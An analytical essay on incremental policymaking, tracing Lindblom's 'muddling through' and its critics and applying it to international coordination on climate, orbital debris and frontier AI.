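# Muddling Through as a Pattern of International Coordination on AI, Climate and Space

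## What muddling through means among states

Muddling through means making policy through small changes to the current position and revising them as results come in, without agreement on a full plan or a final goal. *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959), by the American political scientist Charles Lindblom, made the phrase a technical term for how officials choose among a few options close to current policy. Incrementalism is the wider family of theories that describe or recommend policymaking by small steps.

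Lindblom wrote about officials inside one government, but something similar happens between governments. States facing a disease, a pollutant or a technology that crosses borders rarely settle on a complete scheme. They agree on something small and often voluntary, find out where it fails, and amend it. The International Health Regulations, the basic legal rules on infectious disease, are a typical case. For years they required countries to report outbreaks of only plague, cholera and yellow fever. When the respiratory disease SARS appeared in China in 2002, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks of leaving the country it had spread around the world. Governments then revised the regulations. The economist Scott Barrett, in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), judged the new version much better but still too weak to provide the disease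 surveillance the world needs.

Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a standard work on cooperation between states, already applies Lindblom's vocabulary for domestic politics to international politics. It takes its definition of policy coordination from a later book by Lindblom. By that definition, governments coordinate when they adjust their decisions to avoid, reduce or outweigh the harm that one decision does to another. They need not bargain. One country may change its policy to spare a partner, or act first and wait for the partner to respond. Lindblom calls this kind of coordination, among separate actors with no central coordinator, "partisan mutual adjustment."

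### What it is not

Muddling through is most easily confused with doing nothing, because both look like inaction from a distance. The difference is that when states muddle through, at least some of them adjust their behaviour. Keohane calls it discord when governments see each other's policies as obstacles and make no attempt to fit them together. A communiqué that changes nobody's behaviour, whatever its title, counts as doing nothing.

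States that are muddling through take small steps without an agreed end point, so nobody can say how far along they are. Small steps can also follow a plan, as they did when the World Health Organization set out to eradicate smallpox. Governments then had an end point, no cases anywhere, and could measure each national campaign against it.

Third, muddling through is confused with improvisation in a crisis, and writers do use the term in different ways. Ludlow, in *Europe and the rhetoric of crisis*, describes hesitant decision-makers who muddle through to a mix of responses that eventually eases the worst of an emergency. The political theorist David Runciman argues that muddling through is how advanced democracies normally work, rather than a special response to crises, according to a summary of his 2013 argument by the policy site BST Europe. Runciman's sense is the useful one for studying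 states over decades. Crises still matter in this sense because they often prompt the next revision, as SARS did.

### From hotline to inspected treaty

Some forms of coordination require almost nothing of states. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link without either giving up any weapons. Official dialogues, such as the US–China talks on AI safety, require a little more. By September 2026, the two governments had said they would resume those talks after a two-year halt. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, thought the talks would succeed if each side merely learned enough about the other's fears and precautions to keep suspicion from driving reckless acceleration. Hotlines, dialogues, voluntary pledges and shared reports make up minimal coordination, which requires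 states to do little more than they would alone.

Soft law covers declarations, guidelines and commitments that are not legally binding. Under pledge and review, each state sets its own commitment and the group periodically reviews progress, as in the Paris Agreement on climate change. A treaty in force is legally binding, and *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* cites the rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that the parties must perform it in good faith. But a legal duty does not guarantee enforcement, and a state can leave a treaty if it gives sufficient notice. Some binding treaties, such as the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, have no standing inspectorate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the most demanding treaties, international inspectors visit military sites and chemical plants.

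Most fields contain several of these forms at once. A regime complex is a loose set of overlapping institutions in one field with no single body above them. Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) see a weak regime complex in AI governance and think strengthening it is the most desirable and realistic way forward.

Legal form is a poor guide to what an agreement achieves. Three other measures do better.

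Participation is the number of states that join an agreement. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 was a treaty to cut industrial countries' greenhouse gas emissions. The United States, then the largest emitter, declined to ratify it, which made the treaty much less effective.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes its members depart from what they would have done anyway (*Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, 1996). Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant and would have cut that to 92 without a treaty. A treaty limit of 90 then has a depth of two tonnes, although the government can announce a cut of ten.

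Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. When China hid SARS, it broke no reporting duty under the old health regulations, because they required countries to report only three diseases and SARS was not one of them. A good compliance record may therefore mean only that the rules were easy. Downs and colleagues compare it to a school orchestra that loses three-quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before. One should check whether the orchestra has switched to easier music before concluding that rehearsals are useless.

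### Free riders, conventions and weakest links

The free-rider problem explains much of why international agreements are shallow. A public good benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. A national government can tax everyone to fund such a good, but nobody can tax states, so each state has a reason to wait for the others to pay.

International Task Force on Global Public Goods illustrates the problem using the example of the United States and Canada deciding whether to clean up the Great Lakes. Suppose a clean-up by either country costs that country 3 and gives each country a benefit of 2 (the numbers are invented). In each cell below, the first number is the net gain to the United States and the second is the net gain to Canada.

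| | Canada cleans up | Canada pollutes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cleans up** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **United States pollutes** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

The United States does better by polluting, whatever Canada does. If Canada cleans up, the United States gets 2 by polluting and 1 by cleaning up. If Canada pollutes, the United States gets 0 by polluting and −1 by cleaning up. Canada faces the same payoffs, so both pollute and get 0, though each would get 1 if both cleaned up. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

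Two neighbours can escape it with a treaty that takes effect only if both ratify, and under which each cleans up only as long as the other does. A cheat then gains 2 in the first year and nothing afterwards, while a country that keeps the bargain gains 1 every year. With these numbers, a country does not gain by cheating if it gives each year's gains at least half the weight of the year before. Such an agreement is self-enforcing, which *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains as meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The threat is weaker with more countries, because those that stop cleaning up to punish one cheat also hurt themselves and each other. For example, the other Kyoto countries carried on after the United States stayed out.

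In a pure coordination problem, every player wants to do what the others are doing, and the only difficulty is settling on the same thing. Sweden moved its traffic to the right-hand side of the road in 1967 to match its neighbours, and the change required no foreign inspection. International aviation rules require air traffic controllers to speak English as well as the local language, and no country gains by having controllers whom foreign pilots cannot understand. A meeting and a published standard may be enough to solve such problems. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, complains that scholars generalise from these cases and conclude that cooperation is easy.

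In a weakest-link problem, everyone's safety depends on the least careful actor. Disease eradication is the clearest example, since one country with smallpox keeps the whole world at risk. Suppose acting still costs each country 3, but each receives a benefit of 4 only if both act. Acting together then yields 1 each, acting alone loses 3, and holding back yields 0. Each country wants to act if the other does, but fears acting alone. A country should therefore act only if it thinks the other is more than 75% likely to act.

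Confidence in the other side matters most here. Wagman (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is constrained too. But confidence may not be enough. If the last country would gain too little from eliminating a disease even after all the others had done so, the problem becomes a prisoners' dilemma again. Smallpox eradication also came close to failing, despite its good economics. It took about $100 million in international assistance and saved the world roughly $1.35 billion a year.

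### Climate, space and AI compared

Real problems mix these types, and the mixture differs between the three fields.

| | Climate | Space | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actors that matter** | A few large emitters produce over half of emissions; many small ones produce the rest | A few major space powers, other launching states and large satellite operators | Chiefly the United States, China and a handful of companies |
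| **Speed of change** | Decades | Years | Months |
| **Reversibility of harm** | Very low: much of the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries | Debris falls within years from the lowest orbits, but can take centuries from higher ones | Varies; nobody can recall a model once others have copied it |
| **Ease of observation** | Fairly high | High for objects, low for intentions | Low for software, higher for large data centres |

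Greenhouse gases mix through the whole atmosphere, so a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from. *Why Is International Cooperation Required*, from the open textbook LibreTexts, explains that a safe climate benefits every country regardless of its own actions. This is the Great Lakes problem with nearly 200 countries involved. Most countries will make the first, cheap cuts for their own sake. Deeper cuts raise costs for local industry and can shift polluting production abroad, which economists call trade leakage. Governments can estimate one another's emissions fairly well from fuel records, so secrecy is not the main obstacle. The slow pace leaves time for many rounds of revision, but the gas emitted between rounds keeps warming the planet.

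A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, passing over many states, and no state can own its orbit. At seven or eight kilometres a second, a fragment the size of a bolt can wreck a spacecraft, and the wreck adds more fragments. Orbital debris is therefore partly a weakest-link problem, because one careless operator or one test of an anti-satellite weapon can spoil a band of altitudes for everyone. Ground radar tracks the larger pieces, so a break-up seldom goes unnoticed. It is much harder to tell whether a satellite approaching another is there to inspect, repair or disable it.

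AI crosses borders because companies serve customers worldwide from a few data centres, and because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, can copy them. Competition is also international. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes institutions that favour stronger safeguards but fear losing ground to less cautious rivals. Few actors matter in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats the United States and China as the two countries whose participation is key to any agreement. Chatham House, the London think tank, says that private corporations increasingly control the computing power and the models.

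Having few countries involved ought to help, since a threat between two parties is easier to believe. But the Great Lakes bargain also depends on each country being able to see what the other puts in the water. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that AI can be trained covertly, and that people may not know which capabilities are dangerous until someone has built them. The largest training runs are harder to hide, because they still need buildings, chips and electricity that outsiders can look for. Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, thinks many AI safety advocates are mistaken to model the problem as one of coordination at all.

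### Three claims about muddling through

People who say that states will muddle through on AI or the climate may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

People who say that states muddle through may mean that muddling through is common. This is a claim about the historical record, and a few famous exceptions do not refute it. The Montreal Protocol is one such exception in its results, since it is eliminating almost 100 chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A fair sample of cross-border problems would count against the claim if most had ended either in deep, well-enforced agreements or in no adjustment at all. The sample would have to be drawn from problems, since a list of treaties leaves out every negotiation that failed.

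Or they may mean that muddling through is the baseline, the outcome to expect unless something specific changes it. Chatham House (2026) partly supports this view. It sees little prospect of planned global governance of AI, but it also observes that durable regimes tend to follow disasters, as agreement on nuclear safety norms followed Chernobyl in 1986. Political scientists use the term punctuated equilibrium for long periods of stability or small change interrupted by rare large changes. If coordination follows that pattern, a forecast of more muddling through will be right in most years but wrong in the most important ones. The forecast would fail if the leading powers accepted limits on their own conduct that were subject to inspection, or if the existing small steps lapsed and nothing replaced them.

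The boldest claim about muddling through is that it is good enough, but whether it is depends on the standard. Samm Sacks, a China specialist quoted in ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), set a low standard for the September 2026 summit, saying the two presidents needed only to create political space by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) argues that imperfect mechanisms introduced early are better than perfect ones introduced late, particularly where institutions have to learn. That may well be right, but an arrangement that is better than nothing can still fall far short of what the problem requires and leave the hazard in place. Evidence against the claim that muddling through is good enough would be serious harm that mounts while every state keeps its promises, irreversible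 harm that arrives faster than governments can revise their rules, or small agreements that use up the political will for larger ones.

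## Lindblom's theory of policy by small steps and its critics

Lindblom claimed that officials within a single government usually muddle through, and that they often do better this way than by trying to plan comprehensively. Most of his critics criticized the second claim.

### The root method and the branch method

The 1959 article opens with an official who has to make policy on inflation. Lindblom describes two ways of going about it.

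In what Lindblom calls the root method, an official lists every relevant value in order of importance, including full employment, reasonable business profits and the protection of small savings, and works out how much of one is worth how much of another. The official then sets out every possible policy, from abolishing markets to removing all public controls, compares them with the help of economic theory, and picks the one that yields the most value. Lindblom chose the name because the method starts again from fundamentals each time. Other writers call it synoptic or comprehensive planning.

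In the other approach, the official tries to keep prices level, perhaps while also considering employment, and disregards most other values for the moment. The official considers a few policies, most of them familiar from past disputes. One might hold prices steadier at some risk to jobs, while another might protect jobs but let prices rise a little more. The official predicts their effects from experience with similar small steps, picks one, expects it to work only in part, and returns to the problem later. Lindblom's term "muddling through" refers to this branch method, which builds outward from the current position.

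Lindblom thought nobody could carry out the root method on a large problem. In *Decision-Making in Taxation and Expenditures* (1961), he pointed out that the US federal budget document ran to 2,000 pages and the committee hearings on it to many thousands more, so nobody could compare every item with every other. Dividing the work among committees helps, but somebody still has to fit the pieces together, and each committee develops goals of its own. Planners who aim to consider everything therefore omit things by accident, instead of choosing what to omit as an official using the branch method does.

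Staying close to present policy also makes evidence easier to find, because governments have already tried something similar. In his summary table, reproduced in University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, Lindblom adds that a succession of comparisons greatly reduces the need for theory, a point critics later emphasized.

### Why agreement on a policy replaces agreement on goals

Lindblom thought that officials facing complex problems cannot settle what they want before considering how to get it. Few people can say in general how much inflation they would accept for lower unemployment, but they can choose between a policy with 2% inflation and 6% unemployment and one with 3% and 5%. Anyone who picks the second has accepted one more point of inflation for one less point of unemployment, and might refuse the same trade if inflation were already 10%. Lindblom compares this to buying a car, where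 buyers may not discover that they care about looks until they are comparing cars.

If people discover their goals by choosing, nobody can test a policy against goals agreed beforehand. Lindblom's test is whether the people involved agree on the policy itself. Marketing Variety's *The Test of 'Good' Policy (3b)* (2012) reprints the part of his 1959 article that gives the example of steady support in Congress for extending old-age insurance. Liberals reportedly wanted a stronger welfare programme, and conservatives wanted to weaken union demands for private pensions. A debate about the purpose of old-age insurance would have divided them for no benefit.

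Lindblom's test of a good policy is whether the parties agree on it, even if they disagree about its goals. This appeals to governments with incompatible ideologies, but the test is weak when they can agree on very little, because a treaty that requires no change in their behavior passes easily. The test also leaves out anyone who took no part in the negotiations.

### Why each interest needs a watchdog

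If an official ignores most values, someone else must look after them. In another part of the article, which Marketing Variety's *Relevance as Well as Realism* (2012) reprints, Lindblom supposes that every value that one agency neglects is a major concern of at least one other. Each value then has a watchdog, which can prevent damage or repair it afterwards. He thought the United States came close to this, because people there could organise around almost any interest and agencies responded to pressure. He also admitted that some watchdogs are too weak, and that one agency may destroy a value before another can step in.

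His 1961 paper gives a longer example, in which a president and some advisers agree on a large highway programme to strengthen defence, relieve congestion and help the economy. They don't consider toll-road profits or each state's share of the money, so toll-road authorities and state representatives raise these in Congress. Years later, church leaders notice that people go driving on Sundays instead of attending services, and look for a remedy. They may never connect the lower attendance with the highways, and Lindblom thinks they do not need to.

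Lindblom distinguishes several kinds of partisan mutual adjustment. In atomistic adjustment, each group ignores its effects on the others, who then adapt as best they can. In deferential adjustment, a group avoids any policy that would hurt another. Strategic adjustment covers persuasion, bargains, threats and direct injury. None of these requires the groups to share a goal or even to recognise a common problem.

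Mutual adjustment can still settle on a bad outcome, as when both countries in the Great Lakes example end up polluting. Lindblom defended it by arguing that it often works tolerably well under suitable rules, but he conceded that under other rules it leads to violence, "as between nations".

### What Lindblom revised

In *A Strategy of Decision* (1963), Lindblom and the philosopher David Braybrooke gave the branch method a more formal name, disjointed incrementalism. The method is disjointed because many people study different parts of a problem in different places, with nobody in charge of the whole. They also stressed that such policymaking is remedial, moving away from known ills more than towards an ideal.

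The book also narrowed the theory's scope. Braybrooke and Lindblom sorted decisions by the size of the change and by how well the decision-makers understand it. Comprehensive analysis can work for small, well-understood changes, such as many technical decisions. Disjointed incrementalism suits small, poorly understood changes. It does not cover large changes that nobody understands well, including wars, revolutions, crises and grand opportunities. A critic who says small steps are no guide to a revolution therefore agrees with Braybrooke and Lindblom, though people can reasonably disagree about which problems belong in that last group.

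"Still Muddling, Not Yet Through" (1979), Lindblom's reply to twenty years of criticism, distinguishes incremental politics (changing policy by small steps) from incremental analysis (studying only a limited set of options or consequences). Either can occur without the other. A government may study pensions exhaustively and then phase in reforms over thirty years, or it may go to war after considering only two options.

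The distinction helped Lindblom answer the charge that incrementalism is conservative. A government can change policy quickly by taking small steps often. A programme that grows by 5% a year is 63% larger after ten years, more than if it had expanded once by 30%. Lindblom blamed slow change in the United States partly on the number of people able to veto even a small step. His defence is sound, but it depends on how often the parties can act. An arrangement that needs the consent of nearly 200 governments for each revision will not be revised often.

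Lindblom retreated further on watchdogs, the groups that defend values others neglect. His early work suggested that a counterforce would generally appear when one interest became too strong. Hans Blokland's *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think* reports that he later rejected this outright. Corporations have far more money, knowledge and organisation than other groups, and governments listen to them because voters punish high unemployment. By 1990, according to *Lindblom’s lament*, he also worried that conformity and "political docility" narrow what people are able to think of. A neglected value may then have no watchdog because nobody has noticed the neglect. Greenwood (2015), in *Governance, Coordination, and Evaluation*, notes that some readers see these later writings as a response to critics who thought he had underestimated unequal power.

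### Bad starting points and big decisions

Yehezkel Dror, an Israeli political scientist, replied to the original article in "Muddling Through: 'Science' or Inertia?" (1964). He thought the method worked only under three conditions: present policy must be broadly satisfactory, so that marginal changes bring enough improvement, and both the problem and the means of dealing with it must stay much the same over time. A transport ministry with decent roads meets all three, but a health ministry facing an unknown disease may meet none, because it has no policy to adjust and last year's experience is no guide. Dror also feared that officials would use the theory as an excuse for inertia.

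Frequent small steps partly answer Dror's criticism, since they let a government leave a bad policy quickly. They help less when the problem changes between steps, because an official may then be correcting a past mistake that no longer matters.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni objected that Lindblom had overlooked the decisions that matter most. His 1967 article proposed "mixed scanning", which combines a broad review of the main directions with detailed study of a few options. He compared it to a weather satellite with two cameras, one that covers the whole sky roughly and another that zooms in on anything suspicious. In his view, many small decisions only work out the details of an earlier large one. US defence spending, for instance, roughly doubled as a share of national output after the Korean War began, and later budgets moved by small amounts around the new level.

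This matters for any claim that muddling through is common. Anyone who only counts decisions will find hundreds of small ones and very few large ones, and may conclude that the large ones hardly matter. According to *Incrementalism and Public Policy-Making*, later research found that major departures from existing policy can follow crises or mass public arousal, although Lindblom had thought them extremely rare. Etzioni later acknowledged that his own proposal had attracted much discussion but very little empirical research. His alternative is also hard to distinguish from Lindblom's mature position, which left room for broad thinking about where the small steps should lead.

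Lindblom's argument starts from how little people know. *Assessing incrementalism*, a 2011 review of the theory's assumptions, raises the less familiar objection that ignorance does not by itself make anyone cautious. Leaders who know little may still take a large gamble if they want to look decisive, believe the whole system is failing, and face few institutions that can stop them. In Lindblom's America, most of the caution came from competing interests, and leaders elsewhere may not face the same restraint.

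### A search that stops too soon

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town is deciding how high to build a flood wall, and each metre costs 2 units. A two-metre wall keeps out ordinary floods. Raising it to three or four metres adds no protection, because the next largest flood is a great one that would still pour over it. A five-metre wall keeps out the great flood as well.

| Height of wall (metres) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
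|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Damage prevented** | 0 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| **Cost** | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| **Net benefit** | 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 8 | 6 |

The town council compares the present height with one metre more and one metre less, and changes it only if the result is better. Starting with no wall, it builds one metre for a net benefit of 3, then a second, which raises the net benefit to 4. A third metre would reduce it to 2, so the council stops. It has reached a local peak, a position better than its neighbours. The best wall is five metres high, with a net benefit of 8, but to get there one metre at a time, the council would have to make things worse twice in a row.

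Experience would make matters worse here, because a council that tried a third metre would see no improvement and might sensibly conclude that higher walls are a waste of money. Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner made this kind of objection in "Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All" (1979). People learn the wrong lesson from trial and error when a policy has no effect below some threshold, or when its effects appear long after they have judged it. Recognising these cases takes some theory of how the problem works, and the branch method was supposed to make such theory largely unnecessary. Lindblom's churchgoers are an example of the delay, since people learn nothing about highways from the empty pews unless someone connects the two.

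Some changes cannot be made in small steps. When Sweden moved from driving on the left to driving on the right, all drivers had to switch at the same time.

But even with a threshold, the big plan can turn out worse than the small one. If the town's engineers have underestimated the great flood and the water pours over a five-metre wall, the town will have spent 10 to prevent damage of 8, a net loss of 2, compared with a gain of 4 from the modest wall. On these numbers, the tall wall is the better choice only if the council is more than 60% confident in the engineers' forecast. The case for a large step therefore depends on how good the forecast is, and Lindblom had good reason to doubt forecasts.

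Lustick (1980), in *Explaining the Variable Utility of Disjointed Incrementalism*, argued that the logic of muddling through already implies the limits of small steps. Small steps have an advantage in a complex world because people can try something, see what happens and correct it easily. They have less of an advantage when the results are hidden or correction is difficult. Lustick used this reasoning to explain why fairly centralised, planned organisations develop in certain complex settings, where a simple reading of Lindblom would suggest decentralised ones.

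### Bendor's model

By the 1990s the debate over Lindblom's theory had gone stale. In *A Model of Muddling Through*, Bendor (1995) tried to revive it by turning the informal theory into mathematics and checking which conclusions followed. Bendor models policymakers with limited rationality and examines three of Lindblom's claims separately: that it helps to return to the same problem repeatedly, to have several decision-makers work on it, and to search close to present policy.

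Bendor confirmed the claims about repetition and multiple decision-makers, provided that policy areas do not conflict or conflict only in certain ways. An invented example, much simpler than his model, makes the result plausible. Suppose a ministry considers one new proposal a year. Half the proposals would improve matters by 1 and half would worsen them by 1. The ministry judges each correctly 70% of the time and adopts those it thinks are good. Its average gain is half of 0.7 minus half of 0.3, or 0.2 a year, so repeated decisions improve policy on average despite many mistakes. If three independent reviewers, each also right 70% of the time, decide by majority, the group is right about 78% of the time and the average gain rises to 0.28.

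If there is a second ministry, and each step that benefits one ministry by 1 harms the other by 2, both are worse off by 1 after each takes one successful step. Better reviewers only speed up the damage, because each ministry becomes more skilful at helping itself. Bendor found that with some realistic kinds of conflict, even Lindblom's less controversial claims are wrong. This may be the most important result for relations between states, where one government's gain in security is often another's loss.

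The claim about searching close to present policy did worse, and Bendor concluded that it is invalid in many plausible situations. One way it can fail is that people may judge small changes more accurately but also gain less from them. Suppose officials are right about 80% of small proposals, which gain or lose 1, and only 60% of large ones, which gain or lose 5. If half the proposals of each size are good, small proposals yield an average of 0.3 each and large ones 0.5. If accuracy on the large ones drops to 55%, their average falls to 0.25, below that of the small ones. Which size is better depends on how quickly judgement gets worse as changes grow, and no general argument can settle that. These averages also assume that a loss of 5 is survivable.

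In *Incrementalism*, Bendor (2015) returned to Lindblom's 1959 article, which by then had 8,431 citations on Google Scholar. He judged that Lindblom's case against comprehensive planning had grown stronger, with better evidence on the limits of human thinking and on how conflicting preferences shape policy. Disjointed incrementalism had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but its main parts were thriving separately, especially in computer science and operations research. These parts were searching among options close to the current one, adapting over repeated rounds, and drawing on many minds. They were often combined with calculating the best option, a technique usually associated with comprehensive planning.

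The success of these parts in computing is encouraging, but it does not transfer easily to governments. A program stuck on a local peak can quickly start again from a thousand random points. A government cannot start over in this way, and it usually has to live with the results of each attempt.

### What small steps need in order to work

Lindblom also assumed considerable political consensus. The two main American parties of the 1950s agreed on fundamentals and differed over details, but *Assessing incrementalism* finds that globalisation and domestic "culture wars" have made that assumption untenable. States have no such consensus. Lindblom's concessions and his critics' objections suggest the following conditions, which can be checked for any particular problem between states.

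1. The main states find the present arrangement tolerable. If one of them would rather risk a breakdown than keep it, or if there is no arrangement yet, they have no acceptable position from which to adjust.
2. The problem and the tools for handling it change more slowly than the rules. One can compare the usual time between revisions with the time it takes for the hazard to change character.
3. Results appear soon, and governments can trace them to their causes. This requires monitoring that the main parties trust and a short delay between an action and its harm.
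4. A small step does some good by itself. The condition fails if nothing improves until nearly every state has joined or until a limit passes some threshold.
5. States can survive their mistakes and reverse them at a cost they will actually pay.
6. Every serious interest has a watchdog that can notice harm and has the power to respond in time. Poor countries and future generations are good cases to check.
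7. One state's improvement does not regularly cost the others more than it gains. A useful sign is whether rivals match each other's steps or try to cancel them out.
8. The same states keep returning to the problem. Scheduled reviews count in favour, as long as governments attend them and sometimes change something as a result.
9. The parties accept enough common rules to keep their adjustments from turning violent.

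## Small steps when a mistake may be final

Anyone who muddles through expects to make mistakes and correct them later. That works only if people survive the mistake, notice it in time and can still change course. Most of the policies Lindblom wrote about met these conditions easily. Congress, for example, can replace a bad budget the following year. A technology that could kill millions of people, or that spreads faster than anyone can study it, may not allow a second attempt.

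### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, argued that people can easily change a technology early on, but usually know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Collingridge called this the dilemma of control.

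Collingridge used the car as an example, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, manufacturers could easily have changed its design, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the effects are plain, but the car has undergone what Collingridge called entrenchment, meaning that so many other things depend on it that changing it means changing them too.

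Experience can also make a mistake look correct. Collingridge described electricity planners who assume high demand just in case and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the extra supply by using more, so the forecast seems to have been right.

Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting. He advised choosing technologies whose mistakes people can find and fix quickly and cheaply, and avoiding those with long lead times, very large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. Frontier AI only partly fits that warning. A company can take down a model it runs on its own machines within hours of deciding to, but it cannot recall published weights, and data centres take years and billions of dollars to build.

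He also thought that competition between firms or states makes correction harder, because rivals all pursue the same path and stop looking for others. His remedy, which owes much to Lindblom, was to share power among groups with different interests and give each a veto. Among nearly 200 governments, however, a veto can block a correction as easily as it can block a reckless commitment.

Croy found a gap in the argument. Flexibility costs money, and if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have said how much to spend on watching for it. Even deciding how flexible to be therefore requires some ability to predict. Croy more modestly advises developing several options at once and making sure some are easy to correct. The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that societies have managed risks better where they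 understood how the harm comes about, even if the technology was new.

### How regulators made trial and error safer

Joseph Morone and Edward Woodhouse, who had both worked for Lindblom at Yale, began with the common assumption that the United States had regulated dangerous technologies badly. They then had to explain why it had suffered no catastrophe. *Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse 1988, first published in 1986) covers toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, damage to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect. They found "a surprisingly intelligent process", though an incomplete one.

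According to Morone and Woodhouse, trial and error works well if the effects of errors are mild enough to bear and understandable results arrive fairly soon. When a problem does not meet both conditions, officials are tempted to rely on analysis instead. Morone and Woodhouse recommend changing the problem until trial and error is safe enough to use.

Recombinant DNA research, in which biologists splice genes from one organism into another, is a good example of taking small steps when a mistake may be final. In the mid-1970s many people feared that an altered microbe would escape and start an epidemic. The US National Institutes of Health prohibited six classes of experiment and required containment for all the others. Laboratories had to keep the organisms in, and researchers had to use organisms unlikely to survive outside. Scientists then tested worst cases, concentrating on the strain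 of bacteria that most experiments used. The tests found no serious danger, thousands of experiments caused no known illness, and the agency gradually relaxed its rules until few remained.

Lindblom's official makes small adjustments to present policy. The Institutes also moved in small steps, but they began with strict precautions and relaxed them as evidence came in. An early mistake was therefore likely to delay some research but unlikely to kill anyone.

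Other hazards needed other methods. Once reactors had grown too large for engineers to rely on containment buildings, regulators put more effort into backup cooling systems to keep a fault from becoming a meltdown. When results come too slowly, people can try several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods of enriching uranium. Even trial and error worked better for pesticides than the authors expected. Persuasive evidence against DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, but the delay was tolerable because the harm built up gradually, and American consumers in the 1980s had less to fear from pesticides than those of the 1960s.

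This may carry over only partly to relations between states. Genetic engineering was the easiest of the five cases, since researchers could contain the hazard and test it, and one agency could write the rules. Nobody can contain the atmosphere or run a realistic test on it. Morone and Woodhouse thought international action to protect it was necessary but improbable. They were too pessimistic about ozone, since governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, but more accurate about greenhouse gases.

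The good record is also limited to the United States. In 1984 a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed several thousand people, in what the authors call the worst civilian technological disaster in history. They acknowledge that luck contributed somewhat to the American record, and they leave out military technology, where they think the potential for catastrophe is almost surely greater.

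AI developers can copy the method used in genetic engineering by testing a model in isolation and widening access as results come in. The method protects other countries only if every developer with a comparable model follows it, which makes this a weakest-link problem.

### Wildavsky's case for resilience

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that societies were already taking too many precautions. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written after the Three Mile Island reactor accident, Wildavsky (1979) objected to banning anything whose makers cannot first prove it safe, because people learn only through trial and error. He contrasted anticipation, preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur.

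Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Possible dangers vastly outnumber the ones that materialise, so most precautions guard against things that will never happen and use up resources needed for those that do. Wealth helps with almost any danger. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, repeats Wildavsky's comparison of two earthquakes. The 1971 Los Angeles earthquake killed few people, while a slightly weaker one in Managua the next year killed thousands.

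*Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review of the book, explains what Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, which holds that a whole system stays stable because its parts take risks and some of them fail. When competing firms go bankrupt, for instance, other firms learn from their failures. If countries are the parts, this is a good argument for loose coordination. Nearly 200 governments can try different rules for AI and copy whatever works elsewhere. A single global rule would give up that variety, and any mistake in it would affect every country.

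The argument for muddling through requires failures to stay local. Short points out that spare parts protect a system only if one part can fail without bringing down its backup. A country that writes a bad liability law for AI mostly harms itself, but one that lets a dangerous pathogen escape also endangers other countries.

Wildavsky accepted a version of this limit. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, people must anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky still favored guarding against the most likely or most dangerous evils and leaving the rest to resilience, which is close to what Morone and Woodhouse recommend. The remaining dispute is over which dangers to guard against, and Wildavsky would have kept that list very short. According to Short, he preferred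 anticipation only where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. This test gives the wrong advice when a danger is both final and poorly understood.

Short had two further objections. Scientists and governments find many hazards by looking for them in advance, so resilience depends on some anticipation. And people who suffer from someone else's error may not care that society gains on average. The second objection is stronger between states, because one country may run the experiment while another suffers the harm, and people in the harmed country can't vote in the other's elections. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, finds the two approaches about equally suited to such threats, since people are rarely completely ignorant of them.

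### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, asks what would happen if a technology made mass destruction easy. He imagines that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Physicists could not have known before they did the research that a bomb would be so hard to make, so Bostrom concludes that humanity was lucky.

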